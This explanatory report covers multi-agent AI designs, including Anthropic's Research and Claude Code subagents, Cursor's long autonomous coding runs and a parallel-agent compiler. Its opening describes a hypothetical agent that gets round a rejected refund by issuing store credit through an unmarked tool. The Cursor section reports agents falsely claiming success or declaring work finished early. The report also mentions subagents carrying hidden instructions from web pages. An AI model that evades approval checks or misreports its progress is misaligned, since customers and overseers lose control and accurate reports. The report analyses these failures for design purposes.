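If the reviewer rejects a request, the model receives a rejection message and can try something else. The developer can write that message, for example to tell the model to suggest a safer alternative. But approval applies only to the tools the developer marked. If the refund agent also has an unmarked tool for issuing store credit, it could respond to a rejected refund by giving the customer $60 in credit.

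OpenAI recommends human review for actions such as large refunds, cancelled orders and payments, at least until the developer has more confidence in the agent. The SDK can pause the agent for approval, which may come from the customer, an employee or an automatic rule, depending on the application. OpenAI's sample code for cancelling an order prints "Approval required" and then approves the request automatically.

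## Anthropic's Research system, June 2025

In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent uses subagents as tools to search for different parts of an answer. It creates new subagents for each question by writing their instructions, whereas a developer using OpenAI's SDK defines each specialist in advance.

The feature began in April 2025 as an early beta in the United States, Japan and Brazil. According to Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025), it could search the web and a user's Google Workspace. The Decoder's *Claude gets research upgrade and new app integrations* reported that an early upgrade let it split complex questions into subtasks and spend 5 to 45 minutes on an answer. In June, Anthropic explained the design and published example prompts. The blogger ArthurChiao translated the explanation into Chinese and archived the prompts as they stood then.

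### One question from start to finish

The lead agent first works out what kind of question it has been asked. "Compare EU country tax systems", an example in its prompt, splits into separate questions about each country. Asking what caused the 2008 financial crisis calls for several perspectives on one issue, and asking for the population of Tokyo needs only one subagent.

The lead agent then makes a plan and saves it to memory, a store outside its context window. In the 2025 system, the software cut off any context beyond 200,000 tokens, which could have included the plan. Magentic-One's task ledger does a similar job when the software clears the agents' contexts.

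Some steps have to happen in order. In the tax example, one subagent first finds a list of current EU members. The lead agent decides which features of a tax system to compare, then starts four subagents at once to cover the main countries of northern, western, eastern and southern Europe. Each subagent plans its own searches, reads the most promising pages in full and checks what is still missing after each result. It then sends back a condensed report.

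The lead agent waits for every subagent in a batch to finish. If three finish in four minutes and the fourth takes twelve, the first three reports sit unread for eight minutes. While it waits, the lead agent can't redirect a subagent that has misunderstood its task, and the subagents can't coordinate with each other. Anthropic accepted these drawbacks because waiting made the system simpler, though it expected that letting agents start and report at different times would eventually be worth the added complexity.

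Anthropic reports that starting three to five subagents in parallel, and having each make several tool calls at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

When the four reports arrive, the lead agent decides whether it has enough information. If the southern report covers Italy and Spain but leaves out Greece, the lead agent can start another subagent for Greece, revise the plan or carry on without Greece. Once it stops searching, it writes the final report itself, because its prompt forbids giving that job to a subagent. A citation agent then adds the references, and the user receives the result.

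### Delegation messages

Anthropic's engineers at first let the lead agent send short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then explored the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The lead agent hadn't specified which shortage to research or how the three should divide the work.

The prompt now asks for much more detail. According to the archived version, a delegation message should include these items where they apply:

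- one main objective, if possible
- the form of the result, such as a list or an answer to a specific question
- background on the user's question and how this part fits the plan
- the key questions to answer
- where to start, which sources to trust and which to avoid
- which tools to use
- limits on the scope

Subagents need the background to a request because they work from the lead agent's account of it. If a potter asked about EU taxes in order to sell mugs online, and the lead agent left out the reason, the subagents might search mostly for information on income tax.

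The guidance on sources came partly from human testers, who noticed that early agents tended to choose content farms (sites that produce pages mainly to rank well in search engines) over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. Automated tests had missed this.

The prompt also includes an example message about semiconductors. The subagent receiving it is to research the situation as of 2025, starting with recent quarterly reports from the chipmakers TSMC, Samsung and Intel. The message lists the government programmes to check, and the subagent is also to find current bottlenecks, planned factory capacity and forecasts of when supply will meet demand. A subagent with this message would be unlikely to write about 2021. But the message doesn't separate its work from that of other subagents, so it suits one subagent covering the whole subject better than three sharing it.

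### Effort rules in the prompt

After early agents started 50 subagents for simple queries, Anthropic wrote rules that tie the amount of work to the kind of question. The numbers in the archived prompt differ slightly from those in Anthropic's explanation.

| Kind of question | Anthropic's explanation | Archived prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple fact | 1 agent, 3–10 tool calls | 1 subagent |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 subagents, 10–15 calls each | 2–3 subagents |
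| Question with several sides | no figure | 3–5 subagents |
| Complex research | more than 10 subagents | 5–10 subagents, at most 20 |

Early agents created too many subagents, kept searching when they already had enough results, distracted each other with constant updates, and wrote long, specific queries that found little. Anthropic's engineers found such failures by running the agents with the real prompts and tools and watching each step. To avoid long queries, they told agents to start with short, broad searches and then narrow them.

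In another early failure, agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. This failure is hard for an agent to recognise because an empty result can also mean that the query was poor, and the agent can always try another one. A limit on tool calls ends the search in either case.

Each subagent sets itself a budget before it starts, from under 5 tool calls for an easy task to 15 for a very difficult one. This is partly inconsistent with other instructions in the same prompt, which set a minimum of five calls and a recommended maximum of ten. According to the prompt, the system will terminate a subagent that exceeds 20 tool calls or about 100 sources. The subagent is instructed to stop and report at around 15 calls, which is useful because a terminated subagent might never send its findings.

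The prompt sets no such hard limit on the number of subagents. The lead agent should create no more than 20 "unless strictly necessary", but it decides when more are necessary. Twenty subagents making 20 tool calls each would make 400 calls in total, while the five in the tax comparison, making about 10 each, would make about 50.

Anthropic also relied on the prompt where changing the software would have been more dependable. Subagents had access to a broken tool for evaluating source quality, and Anthropic instructed them never to use it. Removing the tool would have made the instruction unnecessary.

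### How the search ends

The lead agent normally decides when to end the search. Its prompt tells it to stop when further research would bring diminishing returns and it can give a good enough answer, and to stop creating subagents if the work has already taken a very long time. The published design has no equivalent of Magentic-One's stall counter and no second agent to check whether the findings cover the question.

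One of the prompt's examples is a request for the five fastest-growing startups. The lead agent should stop researching once it has identified the likely five with high confidence. This avoids unnecessary work, but a list of five names looks complete even if some are wrong. If all the subagents relied on press coverage, they could miss a fast-growing company that had received none, and their agreement might make the lead agent more confident in the wrong list.

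The lead agent also has to settle anything unclear in the request, because its prompt includes the words "No clarifications will be given" and forbids asking the user questions. In the tax example, it chooses which countries are important and which taxes to compare. Each subagent then gets a bounded task, but those choices determine whether the finished report is useful to the potter.

### The citation agent and results in files

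The lead agent writes its report without citations. The citation agent then receives the report and the source documents, and adds a reference wherever a source directly supports a claim. It may not change anything else, even the spacing. According to its prompt, its output will be compared with the original report after the citations are removed, and rejected if the two differ.

This arrangement stops the citation agent from introducing errors into the text, but also from correcting them. If the report gives a tax rate that no source supports, the citation agent can only leave the sentence without a reference. The user may not notice, because the agent also leaves common knowledge and minor statements uncited. The published design has no step for sending an unsupported claim back to the lead agent.

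Errors can also enter earlier, when a subagent condenses what it read and the lead agent condenses it again. Anthropic compares this to the game of telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it passes from person to person. It suggests that developers let subagents save some results, such as code, reports or charts, in files and send the lead agent only a short reference to each one. This keeps the full result intact, and the lead agent doesn't use tokens to copy it.

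In the tax comparison, each subagent could save a table of rates to a file for the final report to use directly, which would prevent copying errors. Someone would still have to check that the tables fit together, because a lead agent that passed them on without opening them wouldn't notice if one used rates from 2023 and another from 2025.

### What the performance figures compare

In Anthropic's best-known result, a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4, with subagents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research evaluation. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic does not give the underlying scores. Rises from 20 to 38 points and from 50 to 95 would both be gains of about 90%. If the maximum score is 100, the single agent can't have scored more than about 53, because 1.902 times anything higher would exceed 100.

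According to Anthropic, the advantage was especially large on questions with several independent parts, such as finding the board members of many companies. The result is therefore weak evidence about questions where each step depends on the previous one.

Anthropic reported that its agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. A multi-agent system therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

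These are typical figures, not measurements of the same question answered in three ways. People probably gave harder questions to the multi-agent system, so the ratio for any one question could be quite different.

The cost ratio may also be lower, because the subagents can run on a cheaper model. Suppose the subagents use 80% of the tokens, and each of their tokens costs a fifth as much as one of the lead agent's. The average token then costs 36% of the lead agent's price, so a run with 3.75 times as many tokens would cost 1.35 times as much as a single agent on the expensive model, or 35% more. If every agent used the expensive model, the run would cost 275% more.

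Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find information. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. These are correlations, so they don't prove that a larger token budget would have raised the scores by a corresponding amount.

Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". That is plausible, but it makes the 90.2% figure hard to interpret. The systems compared divided the work differently and, if they were typical, also used different numbers of tokens. With the same number of tokens, a single agent might have closed much of the gap, perhaps by making several attempts and choosing the best answer. Anthropic reported no such comparison, though other researchers later tested the two arrangements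 at equal cost.

However, a single agent in 2025 could not easily use four times as many tokens in one run, because its context window would fill up. Willison (2025), who had previously doubted that multi-agent systems were worth the complexity, thought their key benefit was getting around the 200,000-token limit. On this view, delegation makes the extra tokens useful. The gain also can't have come from giving the subagents a stronger model, since they used a weaker one.

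More tokens are not always the best way to improve an agent. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget. The later Opus 4.6 scored 84% on BrowseComp with its reasoning turned off, and Anthropic said it did better that way than with intensive reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents*. This doesn't refute the 2025 finding, because an agent with reasoning off can still use many tokens on searches, but it suggests that what the tokens are used for matters as well as how many there are.

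Anthropic recommended multi-agent systems only for tasks valuable enough to justify the cost. It thought they were a poor fit for work where every agent needs the same context or the parts depend heavily on each other. In June 2025 it put most coding in this category, but it added subagents to its coding product the following month.

### What has changed since 2025

The models behind the 90.2% figure are out of date. Anthropic's *Release notes* record that the company removed Opus 4 from its app in January 2026. The app began compacting long conversations in November 2025, and Sonnet 4.6 launched in February 2026 with a million-token context window in beta. These changes weaken the case for using subagents to get around a 200,000-token limit, but some of that case remains because agents can become unreliable long before the window is full.

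The way users reach Research has also changed. In September 2026 Anthropic began combining ordinary chat with Cowork, its mode for longer tasks, and in October extended the change to business customers (Anthropic, *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*, 2026). Users no longer have to choose a mode, because the model selects a quick answer or a long job based on the request. Research remains available through the command `/deep-research` or a menu (Vonk, *Cowork and chat become one Claude*, 2026).

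Vonk mainly objects that the same model chooses how to handle a task and carries it out, so nothing independent checks whether it chose well. A user who wanted a short answer might get half an hour of work. The effort rules of 2025 had the same weakness, since the lead agent had to classify a question before it could apply them, but the user had at least decided then that the question was worth researching.

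By default, the merged product asks before each action, but users can switch to a setting that relies on automated safety checks instead. Anthropic also announced that Claude now asks when something is unclear, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat And Cowork Into One Unified Assistant* (2026). This is the opposite of the lead agent's instructions in 2025. The announcement was about the assistant as a whole, so it doesn't establish whether a research run will stop to ask a question.

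### The editable plan in Gemini Deep Research

Google released Gemini Deep Research in December 2024. It produces a multi-step plan for the user to approve before it starts, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini Deep Research tool is here*. According to Popular Science's *How to use Google Deep Research to save hours of time*, the user can click "Edit plan" to ask for more attention to one area or add another, and Gemini revises the plan after each suggestion. The research begins when the user clicks "Start research".

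Users can also choose the sources, for example by leaving out Google Search and using only their own files. The report usually takes 5 to 10 minutes. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes limits on how many requests a user can make per day and run at once. Since these limits apply to the number of requests, a user has no reason to keep a plan short except to save time.

Anthropic's help page *Use research on Claude* describes a simpler process in which the user turns on Research and asks a question, and Claude begins. It doesn't mention a plan to approve, but a course from the company TechWolf tells users to edit Claude's proposed plan before approving it, so some users may see one. Research counts towards the same usage limits as ordinary chat but uses them up faster, so a misunderstood question wastes more of the user's allowance.

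An editable plan could help with the potter's question. If Gemini proposed to compare income tax, company tax and sales tax in the largest EU countries, the potter could remove the first two and ask about the rules for small foreign sellers. With the 2025 version of Research, the potter would have had to think of this before asking, or discover the problem in the finished report. An experienced user might well write a precise question and not need the plan.

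A plan can't settle questions that arise only during the search. Gemini might find that two official sites give different thresholds for registering to pay sales tax, or that one country is about to change its rules. The potter approved the plan before these questions came up, so Gemini has to decide how far to pursue them and when it has read enough.

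## Subagents in Claude Code, July 2025 to November 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. Its lead agent works in what Anthropic calls the main conversation, where the user types requests and reads the results. When Anthropic added subagents in July 2025, each was a specialist that did one job, usually while the lead agent waited. By November 2026, subagents could start their own subagents, inherit the whole conversation, and keep running while the lead agent did something else. Anthropic had also added, changed or removed most of the limits on them.

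### Subagent files in 2025

In 2025, a user created a subagent by writing a text file with a name, a description, an optional list of tools and a set of instructions. One of Anthropic's first examples is a code reviewer. According to its description, the lead agent should use it immediately after writing or changing code. Its instructions are to check for problems such as duplicated code, exposed passwords and poor test coverage, and to report them in order of priority. A team could store the file with its project so that everyone used the same reviewer.

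The user describes each subagent in advance, as a developer does with OpenAI's SDK, but the lead agent decides when to use it by comparing the request with the descriptions of the available subagents. The lead agent could therefore fail to use a good reviewer if its description was vague. Anthropic suggested adding phrases such as "MUST BE USED" to encourage delegation. Users could also ask for a subagent by name. The 2026 version adds an @-mention, which makes the subagent run, although the lead agent still writes its task.

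Claude Code enforces a subagent's tool list. If the subagent's file has no list, the subagent gets all the lead agent's tools. If the list contains only tools for reading and searching, the subagent can't edit files, regardless of its instructions. But the code reviewer's list includes Bash, which can run commands that change or delete files. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the documentation as of November 2026, also gives a researcher Bash in one example, yet describes the researcher as unable to write files. A safer example gives a subagent Bash for reading a database and adds a script that inspects each command and blocks any that would change the data.

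### One layer, and a lead agent that waited

Anthropic's 2025 instructions don't explain whether a subagent could start others or what the lead agent did while a subagent worked. Later sources answer most of this. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a blog post from June 2026, reports that subagents could not start others until that month, and that the old rule still appeared in three places in the official documentation. The post dates the rule back two years, longer than subagent files had existed, but its description of the documentation is specific enough to be credible.

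Anthropic's *Week 27 · June 29* (2026) announced that the lead agent would now keep working while subagents ran, "instead of pausing the conversation to wait". Pausing must therefore have been normal before July 2026, though not universal, since release notes from Anthropic (2026) already mention background subagents in May.

With only one layer, the lead agent could start many subagents, but those subagents could not start their own. The drawback was that a large job stayed with one subagent even if parts of it could have run in parallel.

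### What a new subagent sees

Suppose a programmer at an online bookshop asks Claude Code to make the checkout page faster and mentions in passing that the discount rules must not change, because the accountants depend on them. The lead agent reads a dozen files, then starts a subagent to speed up the price calculation.

In the November 2026 design, that subagent starts with its own instructions, the lead agent's delegation message, and a snapshot showing which files have changed. It also gets the project's CLAUDE.md files, in which users write standing instructions for Claude. According to Anthropic, it does not receive the conversation, the files the lead agent has read, or the notes the lead agent keeps between sessions. So the discount rules reach it only if the lead agent mentions them in the delegation message or the programmer wrote them in CLAUDE.md.

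Claude Code removes the tool for asking the user questions from every subagent except a fork, a type that copies the whole conversation. If the task is unclear, any other subagent has to guess or put the question in its report. The user can open a subagent's transcript and send it a message, but has to notice the problem first. In practice, the lead agent has to settle what the user wants before it delegates.

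### The Explore agent

Claude Code also comes with ready-made subagents. One of them, Explore, searches a codebase without changing it. The lead agent tells Explore how thorough to be: "quick" for a single lookup, "medium" for a balanced search, or "very thorough". In the bookshop, Explore might read forty files to find every file that calculates a price, then return a list of six, which keeps the other thirty-four out of the lead agent's context.

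Explore starts without the CLAUDE.md files or the snapshot of changes to save time and tokens. Anthropic reasons that the lead agent still has those instructions when it reads the results. That is enough for rules about how to write code, but Explore itself needs any rules about where to search. If CLAUDE.md tells agents to ignore a folder of outside code, Explore may search it anyway, so Anthropic advises users to repeat such rules in the request.

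The Explore subagent has become more expensive to run. According to Claude Fast's copy of the release notes, Explore launched on 15 October 2025 running on Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model. Since July 2026 it has normally used the same model as the main conversation. When that model is Fable, the most expensive one available, Explore uses the cheaper Opus for most users. Users who prefer Haiku can write their own subagent named Explore and set it to use that model.

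### Forks

A fork is a subagent that inherits the whole conversation, along with the lead agent's instructions, tools and model. In the bookshop example, the lead agent wouldn't need to give a fork the discount rules. Only the fork's result is added to the main conversation, not its tool calls. Anthropic recommends forks when a fresh subagent would need too much background, or for trying several approaches from the same starting point. The user can start a fork with a command, and since August 2026 the lead agent has also been able to start one on its own by default. A fork can't start another fork.

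A fork is often inexpensive because its first request reuses the computation already stored for the main conversation. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. If the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, reading it once from the cache costs 2 cents. A fresh subagent that had to gather the same 100,000 tokens from files would cost at least 80 cents.

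The fork costs those 2 cents again on every turn, however, so a short delegation message is cheaper for a job that needs little of the conversation. A fork keeps the lead agent's context tidy, but it inherits every failed search the lead agent has made, the kind of clutter that Xia and colleagues linked to giving up.

### Working in the background

By default, the lead agent no longer waits for the subagents it starts. It keeps working, and each subagent's report arrives as a notification in a later turn. In ordinary interactive sessions, the lead agent can choose to wait only if the user turns forks off. In Anthropic's 2025 Research system, the lead agent always waited.

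A subagent that starts its own subagents normally waits for all of them to finish before it reports, so the lead agent gets one summary covering its work and theirs.

When a subagent works in the background, the lead agent can change the code that the subagent is using. If the lead agent sends the reviewer to inspect the checkout code and then continues editing it, the review may describe code that no longer exists. Two agents can also edit the same file. To prevent this, a user can give a subagent a separate copy of the project. By default, that copy comes from the project's main branch, not from the version the lead agent is working on, so a subagent sent to test this morning's changes might receive a copy without them.

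Claude Code scans a subagent's report for text that imitates system messages before the lead agent reads it, since the subagent may have read a web page with hidden instructions. It also labels the report as written by the subagent, without the user's authority. The scan doesn't check whether the text is malicious or the findings are true.

### Resuming a finished subagent

When a subagent finishes, Claude Code keeps its full history, and the lead agent can send it another message. Suppose the reviewer has read the checkout code and the programmer now wants a review of the login code, which uses many of the same functions. Resuming the reviewer saves it from reading those functions again. The old findings also stay in its context, so a new subagent might be better for an independent second opinion.

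Explore can't resume, because it works only once and returns no address for further messages. If the lead agent messages a subagent that the user has stopped, Claude Code refuses to deliver the message and tells the lead agent that the subagent was cancelled.

### Model and effort as cost controls

A user can control costs by giving subagents a cheaper model. Sonnet 5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a quarter of Fable 5.2's price. A subagent that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 5,000 costs $1.80 on Fable 5.2 and $0.45 on Sonnet 5, ignoring caching.

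In October 2025, according to Anthropic, subagents ran on Sonnet by default, unless their files specified another model. By November 2026, the default was the model used by the agent that started them. A user who chooses Fable for a difficult conversation now also pays Fable prices for routine subagents, unless their files specify a cheaper model.

Even then, the lead agent can override the model named in the file by specifying another when it starts a subagent. An organisation or user can set two options that force one model on nearly every subagent and stop the lead agent from choosing. Forks still use the model of the conversation they copy.

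The other control is the effort level, which ranges from "low" to "max". At higher levels, the model works harder on a problem but is slower and costs more. A search for file names might use a low level and a security review a higher one. A subagent on the main conversation's model normally uses the level the user picked for the session. Since 3 November 2026, a subagent on a different model has used the level saved for that model or the model's default. A user who sets a Fable session to low effort to save money may therefore still have Sonnet subagents working at a higher level.

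### How the limits changed during 2026

On 10 June 2026, the release described in Anthropic's *v2.1.172* let subagents start subagents of their own, up to five levels deep. According to Anthropic's *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026), the depth limit was meant to prevent "runaway concurrent trees". In their July study, Barbaste and colleagues listed this kind of nesting as the most elaborate form of orchestration in the eleven coding agents they examined.

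Anthropic cut back Claude Code's use of subagents that same month. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026) reports that from 19 July, Anthropic told Claude not to start subagents unless the user asked for them or named a type. Tech Dev Notes interpreted this as a way to keep small jobs cheap. Two days later, another release capped concurrent subagents at 20 and turned nesting off by default (Classmethod, *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates*, 2026).

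Anthropic later relaxed some of these restrictions. In August it removed a separate cap of 200 subagents per session, so that Claude Code would no longer refuse new ones in long sessions (Anthropic, *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026*, 2026). By late November nesting was on again, with a default of three layers below the main conversation. The documentation also describes the lead agent as delegating automatically, so the July instruction may no longer apply.

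### How large a tree can grow

The depth limit sets how many layers of subagents can exist below the lead agent. With a limit of three layers, if every agent above the last layer starts four subagents, there are 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 subagents in total. In general, if each of those agents starts *b* subagents and the limit is *d* layers, the total is *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ.

| Layers allowed | Each agent starts 2 | Each agent starts 4 | Each agent starts 10 |
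| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 20 | 110 |
| 3 | 14 | 84 | 1,110 |
| 5 | 62 | 1,364 | 111,110 |

Real trees will usually be much smaller, because most tasks don't split evenly and many subagents have no reason to delegate. But the table shows why reducing the depth limit from five to three mattered more than it might seem. It also shows that a depth limit alone doesn't guarantee a small tree, because the limit doesn't restrict how many subagents each agent starts.

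A subagent in the third layer doesn't have the tool for starting other subagents, so it must do its task itself. Users can change the depth limit, and setting it to 1 turns nesting off.

### What the limit of 20 prevents

The limit on simultaneous subagents would stop the tree of 84 partway. The first two layers contain 4 + 16 = 20 subagents. If all of them count as running, the next attempt to start one fails, and the error message includes an instruction not to retry. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026), Claude then does the work directly or asks the user to raise the limit. The 16 subagents in the second layer would probably do the work themselves, and most of the third layer would never start.

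Anthropic doesn't specify whether a subagent counts as running while it waits for its own subagents. If waiting subagents don't count, the four in the first layer leave room for a few third-layer subagents to start before the limit blocks the rest. Either way, the limit prevents 84 agents from using tokens and editing files at once.

The limit allows 20 subagents to run at once, so 84 can still run in turn. If each takes ten minutes, all 84 can finish in under an hour, and 960 could finish in an eight-hour day at full use. The old cap of 200 per session would have stopped that eight-hour run after about 100 minutes, but it would also have stopped a user who had legitimately kept one session open for weeks. Without the cap, the total depends on how often the lead agent delegates.

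The number of subagents running at once can also exceed the limit of 20. A resumed subagent counts toward the limit, but Claude Code doesn't check for a free place before resuming it. Claude Code also never blocks a fork that the user starts. It doesn't enforce the limit at all in sessions using "ultracode", a setting that Anthropic documents alongside effort levels, so the whole tree of 84 could run at once. Dynamic workflows, introduced in May 2026, have separate limits. In these, the lead agent writes a script that can coordinate hundreds of agents.

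A user who wants to limit the total can set the dollar cap described earlier, which Anthropic did not extend to subagents until July 2026, according to its *Week 30 · July 20–24, 2026* (2026). The cap is the more useful limit for someone worried about the bill, because 84 short searches on a cheap model can cost less than five long reviews on an expensive one.

### The turn cap and partial results

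A subagent's file can limit the number of turns it takes. When the subagent reaches that limit, Claude Code returns the subagent's output so far. Since late August 2026, Claude Code has also marked that output as partial.

Suppose the bookshop's reviewer reaches its 15-turn cap after checking 25 of 40 files. The lead agent receives the findings for those 25 files with a warning that the review is incomplete. Without the warning, it might have taken "no serious problems found" to apply to all 40. The lead agent can resume the reviewer, check the remaining files itself, or tell the user what is missing. In OpenAI's SDK, the manager gets only an error message by default.

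The cap appears to limit each run of the reviewer rather than the whole job, because the lead agent can resume the reviewer any number of times and each resumption starts a new run. When a run reaches the cap, the lead agent has to decide whether more work is worthwhile, and the user isn't necessarily involved in that decision.

Claude Code also stops a subagent if the model's response stalls for 10 minutes, a rule that Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates to April. This catches broken connections but doesn't stop a subagent that keeps running useless searches. Magentic-One's stall counter was meant to catch that kind of wasted effort.

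### Agent teams

Subagents all belong to one session, and each normally reports to the agent that started it. An agent team consists of separate Claude Code sessions, called teammates, that the lead agent starts and supervises. Teammates can message one another and can create and update tasks on a shared list. Users have to enable teams before the lead agent can start one.

In a larger redesign of the bookshop, one teammate might rebuild the payment page, another change the database, and a third write tests. If a test fails, the tester can directly tell the teammate rebuilding the payment page. With ordinary subagents, the tester would usually report to the lead agent, which would have to pass the problem on. Anthropic recommends separate sessions for work that has to keep running in parallel or won't fit in one context window.

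The distinction between subagents and teammates is becoming less clear. According to *Claude Code Digest* (2026), by April users could start a teammate from a subagent's file, so an existing security reviewer could work in either role. Subagents with the messaging tool also receive a list of other named agents they can contact.

When teams are enabled, Claude Code usually launches a new subagent as a teammate if the lead agent gives it a name. The limit of 20 doesn't apply to teammates. A teammate started this way also works in the user's own project folder, even if its file asks for a separate copy, so an experiment meant to be isolated could change the real files.

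The shared task list isn't always available. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic removed the task tools by default from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and newer models, though users can switch them back on. Teammates running inside the user's session follow that session's setting. Without the tools, teammates can still divide the work by sending messages, but they have no shared record of which parts are finished or not yet started.

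## Long autonomous runs and trained lead agents, from January 2026

Most of the runs described so far last minutes or hours, with a user nearby to correct mistakes. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, published an account of agents that had worked on one project for about a week without human input. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the company arrived at its design, and Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, published about a month later, explains what had changed since.

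Lin began building a web browser with a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, asked it for a detailed plan, and repeatedly told it to keep going. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the project and often reported success when it was far from finished.

### Agents of equal rank

Lin next tried several agents with equal status. They coordinated through a shared file, in which each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its progress. A lock let only one agent write to the file at a time, so that two agents would not claim the same task.

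Some agents kept the lock too long or failed to release it, and others wrote to the file without holding it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for it.

Cursor then dropped the lock. Any agent could read the file, but the software rejected an update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Suppose the browser needs a new page layout system that would affect forty files. An agent that takes this on will probably conflict with other agents' changes, while an agent that corrects an error message won't. If every agent can choose its own work and none is responsible for the whole browser, the new layout system may never get built.

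### Planners, workers and a judge

Cursor's solution was to give the agents different roles. In Lin's January account, planners explore the code and create tasks, and they can start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker takes one task, finishes it and submits the change, without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue. If the work continues, the next cycle starts fresh, which helps keep agents from drifting away from the goal or fixating on one problem.

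Lin's later account describes an early version in more detail. A planner set out what the cycle should deliver, and an executor started the workers and made sure they delivered it. The judge then decided whether the executor had completed the plan and whether to run another cycle. Cursor's judge was a separate agent, though still a language model, and it assessed the cycle as a whole, whereas Magentic-One's Orchestrator answers such questions about a plan it wrote itself.

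In this version, each cycle took as long as its slowest worker needed, and agents heading in the wrong direction couldn't correct course until the next cycle. Cursor therefore combined the planner and executor into one agent that ran continuously. It also removed the judge, because the agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to completion.

The combined agent then started doing the workers' jobs itself, created too few tasks and declared the project finished too early. Lin thinks it had too many responsibilities, including judging when to stop. The final design separates planning from coding again but has no judge. A root planner is responsible for the user's whole request, and subplanners for parts of it. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a note on what it did, any concerns and any departures from the task. A planner keeps receiving these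 notes after it decides it is done, and they can lead it to plan more work.

The two accounts differ on which design built the browser. The January post presents the week-long run as a test of the system with a judge, while the later account gives the run's figures after describing the design without a judge.

Planners can keep working for a long time. On 22 January, Lin demonstrated a run that was working on how the browser styles pages. A screenshot in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) shows that after almost 46 hours, workers had finished 232 tasks and were working on another 111, and none of the nine planners had finished.

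### What the browser run produced

The agents wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once across several large machines. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

Two days after Cursor's post, embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, reported that the browser's published code failed to compile, with 34 errors. None of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly. Cursor's post showed a video of the browser but did not identify a version that readers could build.

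Lin replied in part that Cursor had never intended the browser for outside use and had deliberately accepted a low, steady rate of small errors. When the system required every change to be correct, one typo could halt it, and many agents would rush to fix the same mistake and get in each other's way. Lin acknowledges that a release would need a final cleanup. This explains why many versions didn't compile, but not why Cursor announced the project without preparing one that did.

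In the demonstration for Willison, the browser loaded Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, was turned off.

Gregory Terzian, a maintainer of the browser engine Servo who posts as polyglotfacto, raised a more serious objection. Terzian argued that the code controlling when a page is redrawn was based on a misreading of the web standards. A final cleanup wouldn't answer this objection, because code based on a misreading can still compile. Terzian also argued that unsupervised agents could not design a working browser, that people need to make the design decisions and review the work at intervals, and that a judge agent is no substitute for a human responsible for the code.

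The blogger embedding-shapes later built a simpler browser with a single Codex agent. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that this took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million lines for Cursor's browser. Cursor's project was more ambitious and was mainly a test of the agents, so the comparison isn't fair to it, but it suggests that a basic browser doesn't need thousands of agents if a person is steering a single agent.

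Cursor also used long-running agents on its own product. In one project, the agents spent more than three weeks moving its code from one web library to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed early automated checks but still needed careful review.

### A C compiler without a lead agent

In February 2026 Anthropic published another experiment with agents of equal rank, with much better results. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, and cost just under $20,000. Carlini calls this an agent team, but it had no lead agent, unlike the Claude Code feature of the same name.

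An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file, with a name such as "parse_if_statement", to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control software made the second one choose a different task. The agent then did the work, merged it with the other agents' changes and deleted the file. A script started a new session with an empty context, and the next agent usually picked whatever problem seemed most obvious.

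Locks probably worked better here because each one covered a single task. Cursor's agents all had to write to the same file, so they waited for each other even when choosing different tasks. Carlini's agents collided only when they chose the same task. Their large set of tests may also have helped, because each failing test was a ready-made task and a hard problem stayed visible until an agent fixed it. These explanations remain uncertain because the projects also used different models, and neither company compared the two kinds of lock directly.

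The method stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, the operating system. This was one huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved the problem with a new test that compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault was probably in the files that the agents' compiler had handled, and an agent could narrow it down by compiling some of those with GCC instead. Different agents could then work on different bugs. In a design with a lead agent, dividing the task would have been the lead agent's job, but here Carlini did it by changing the test.

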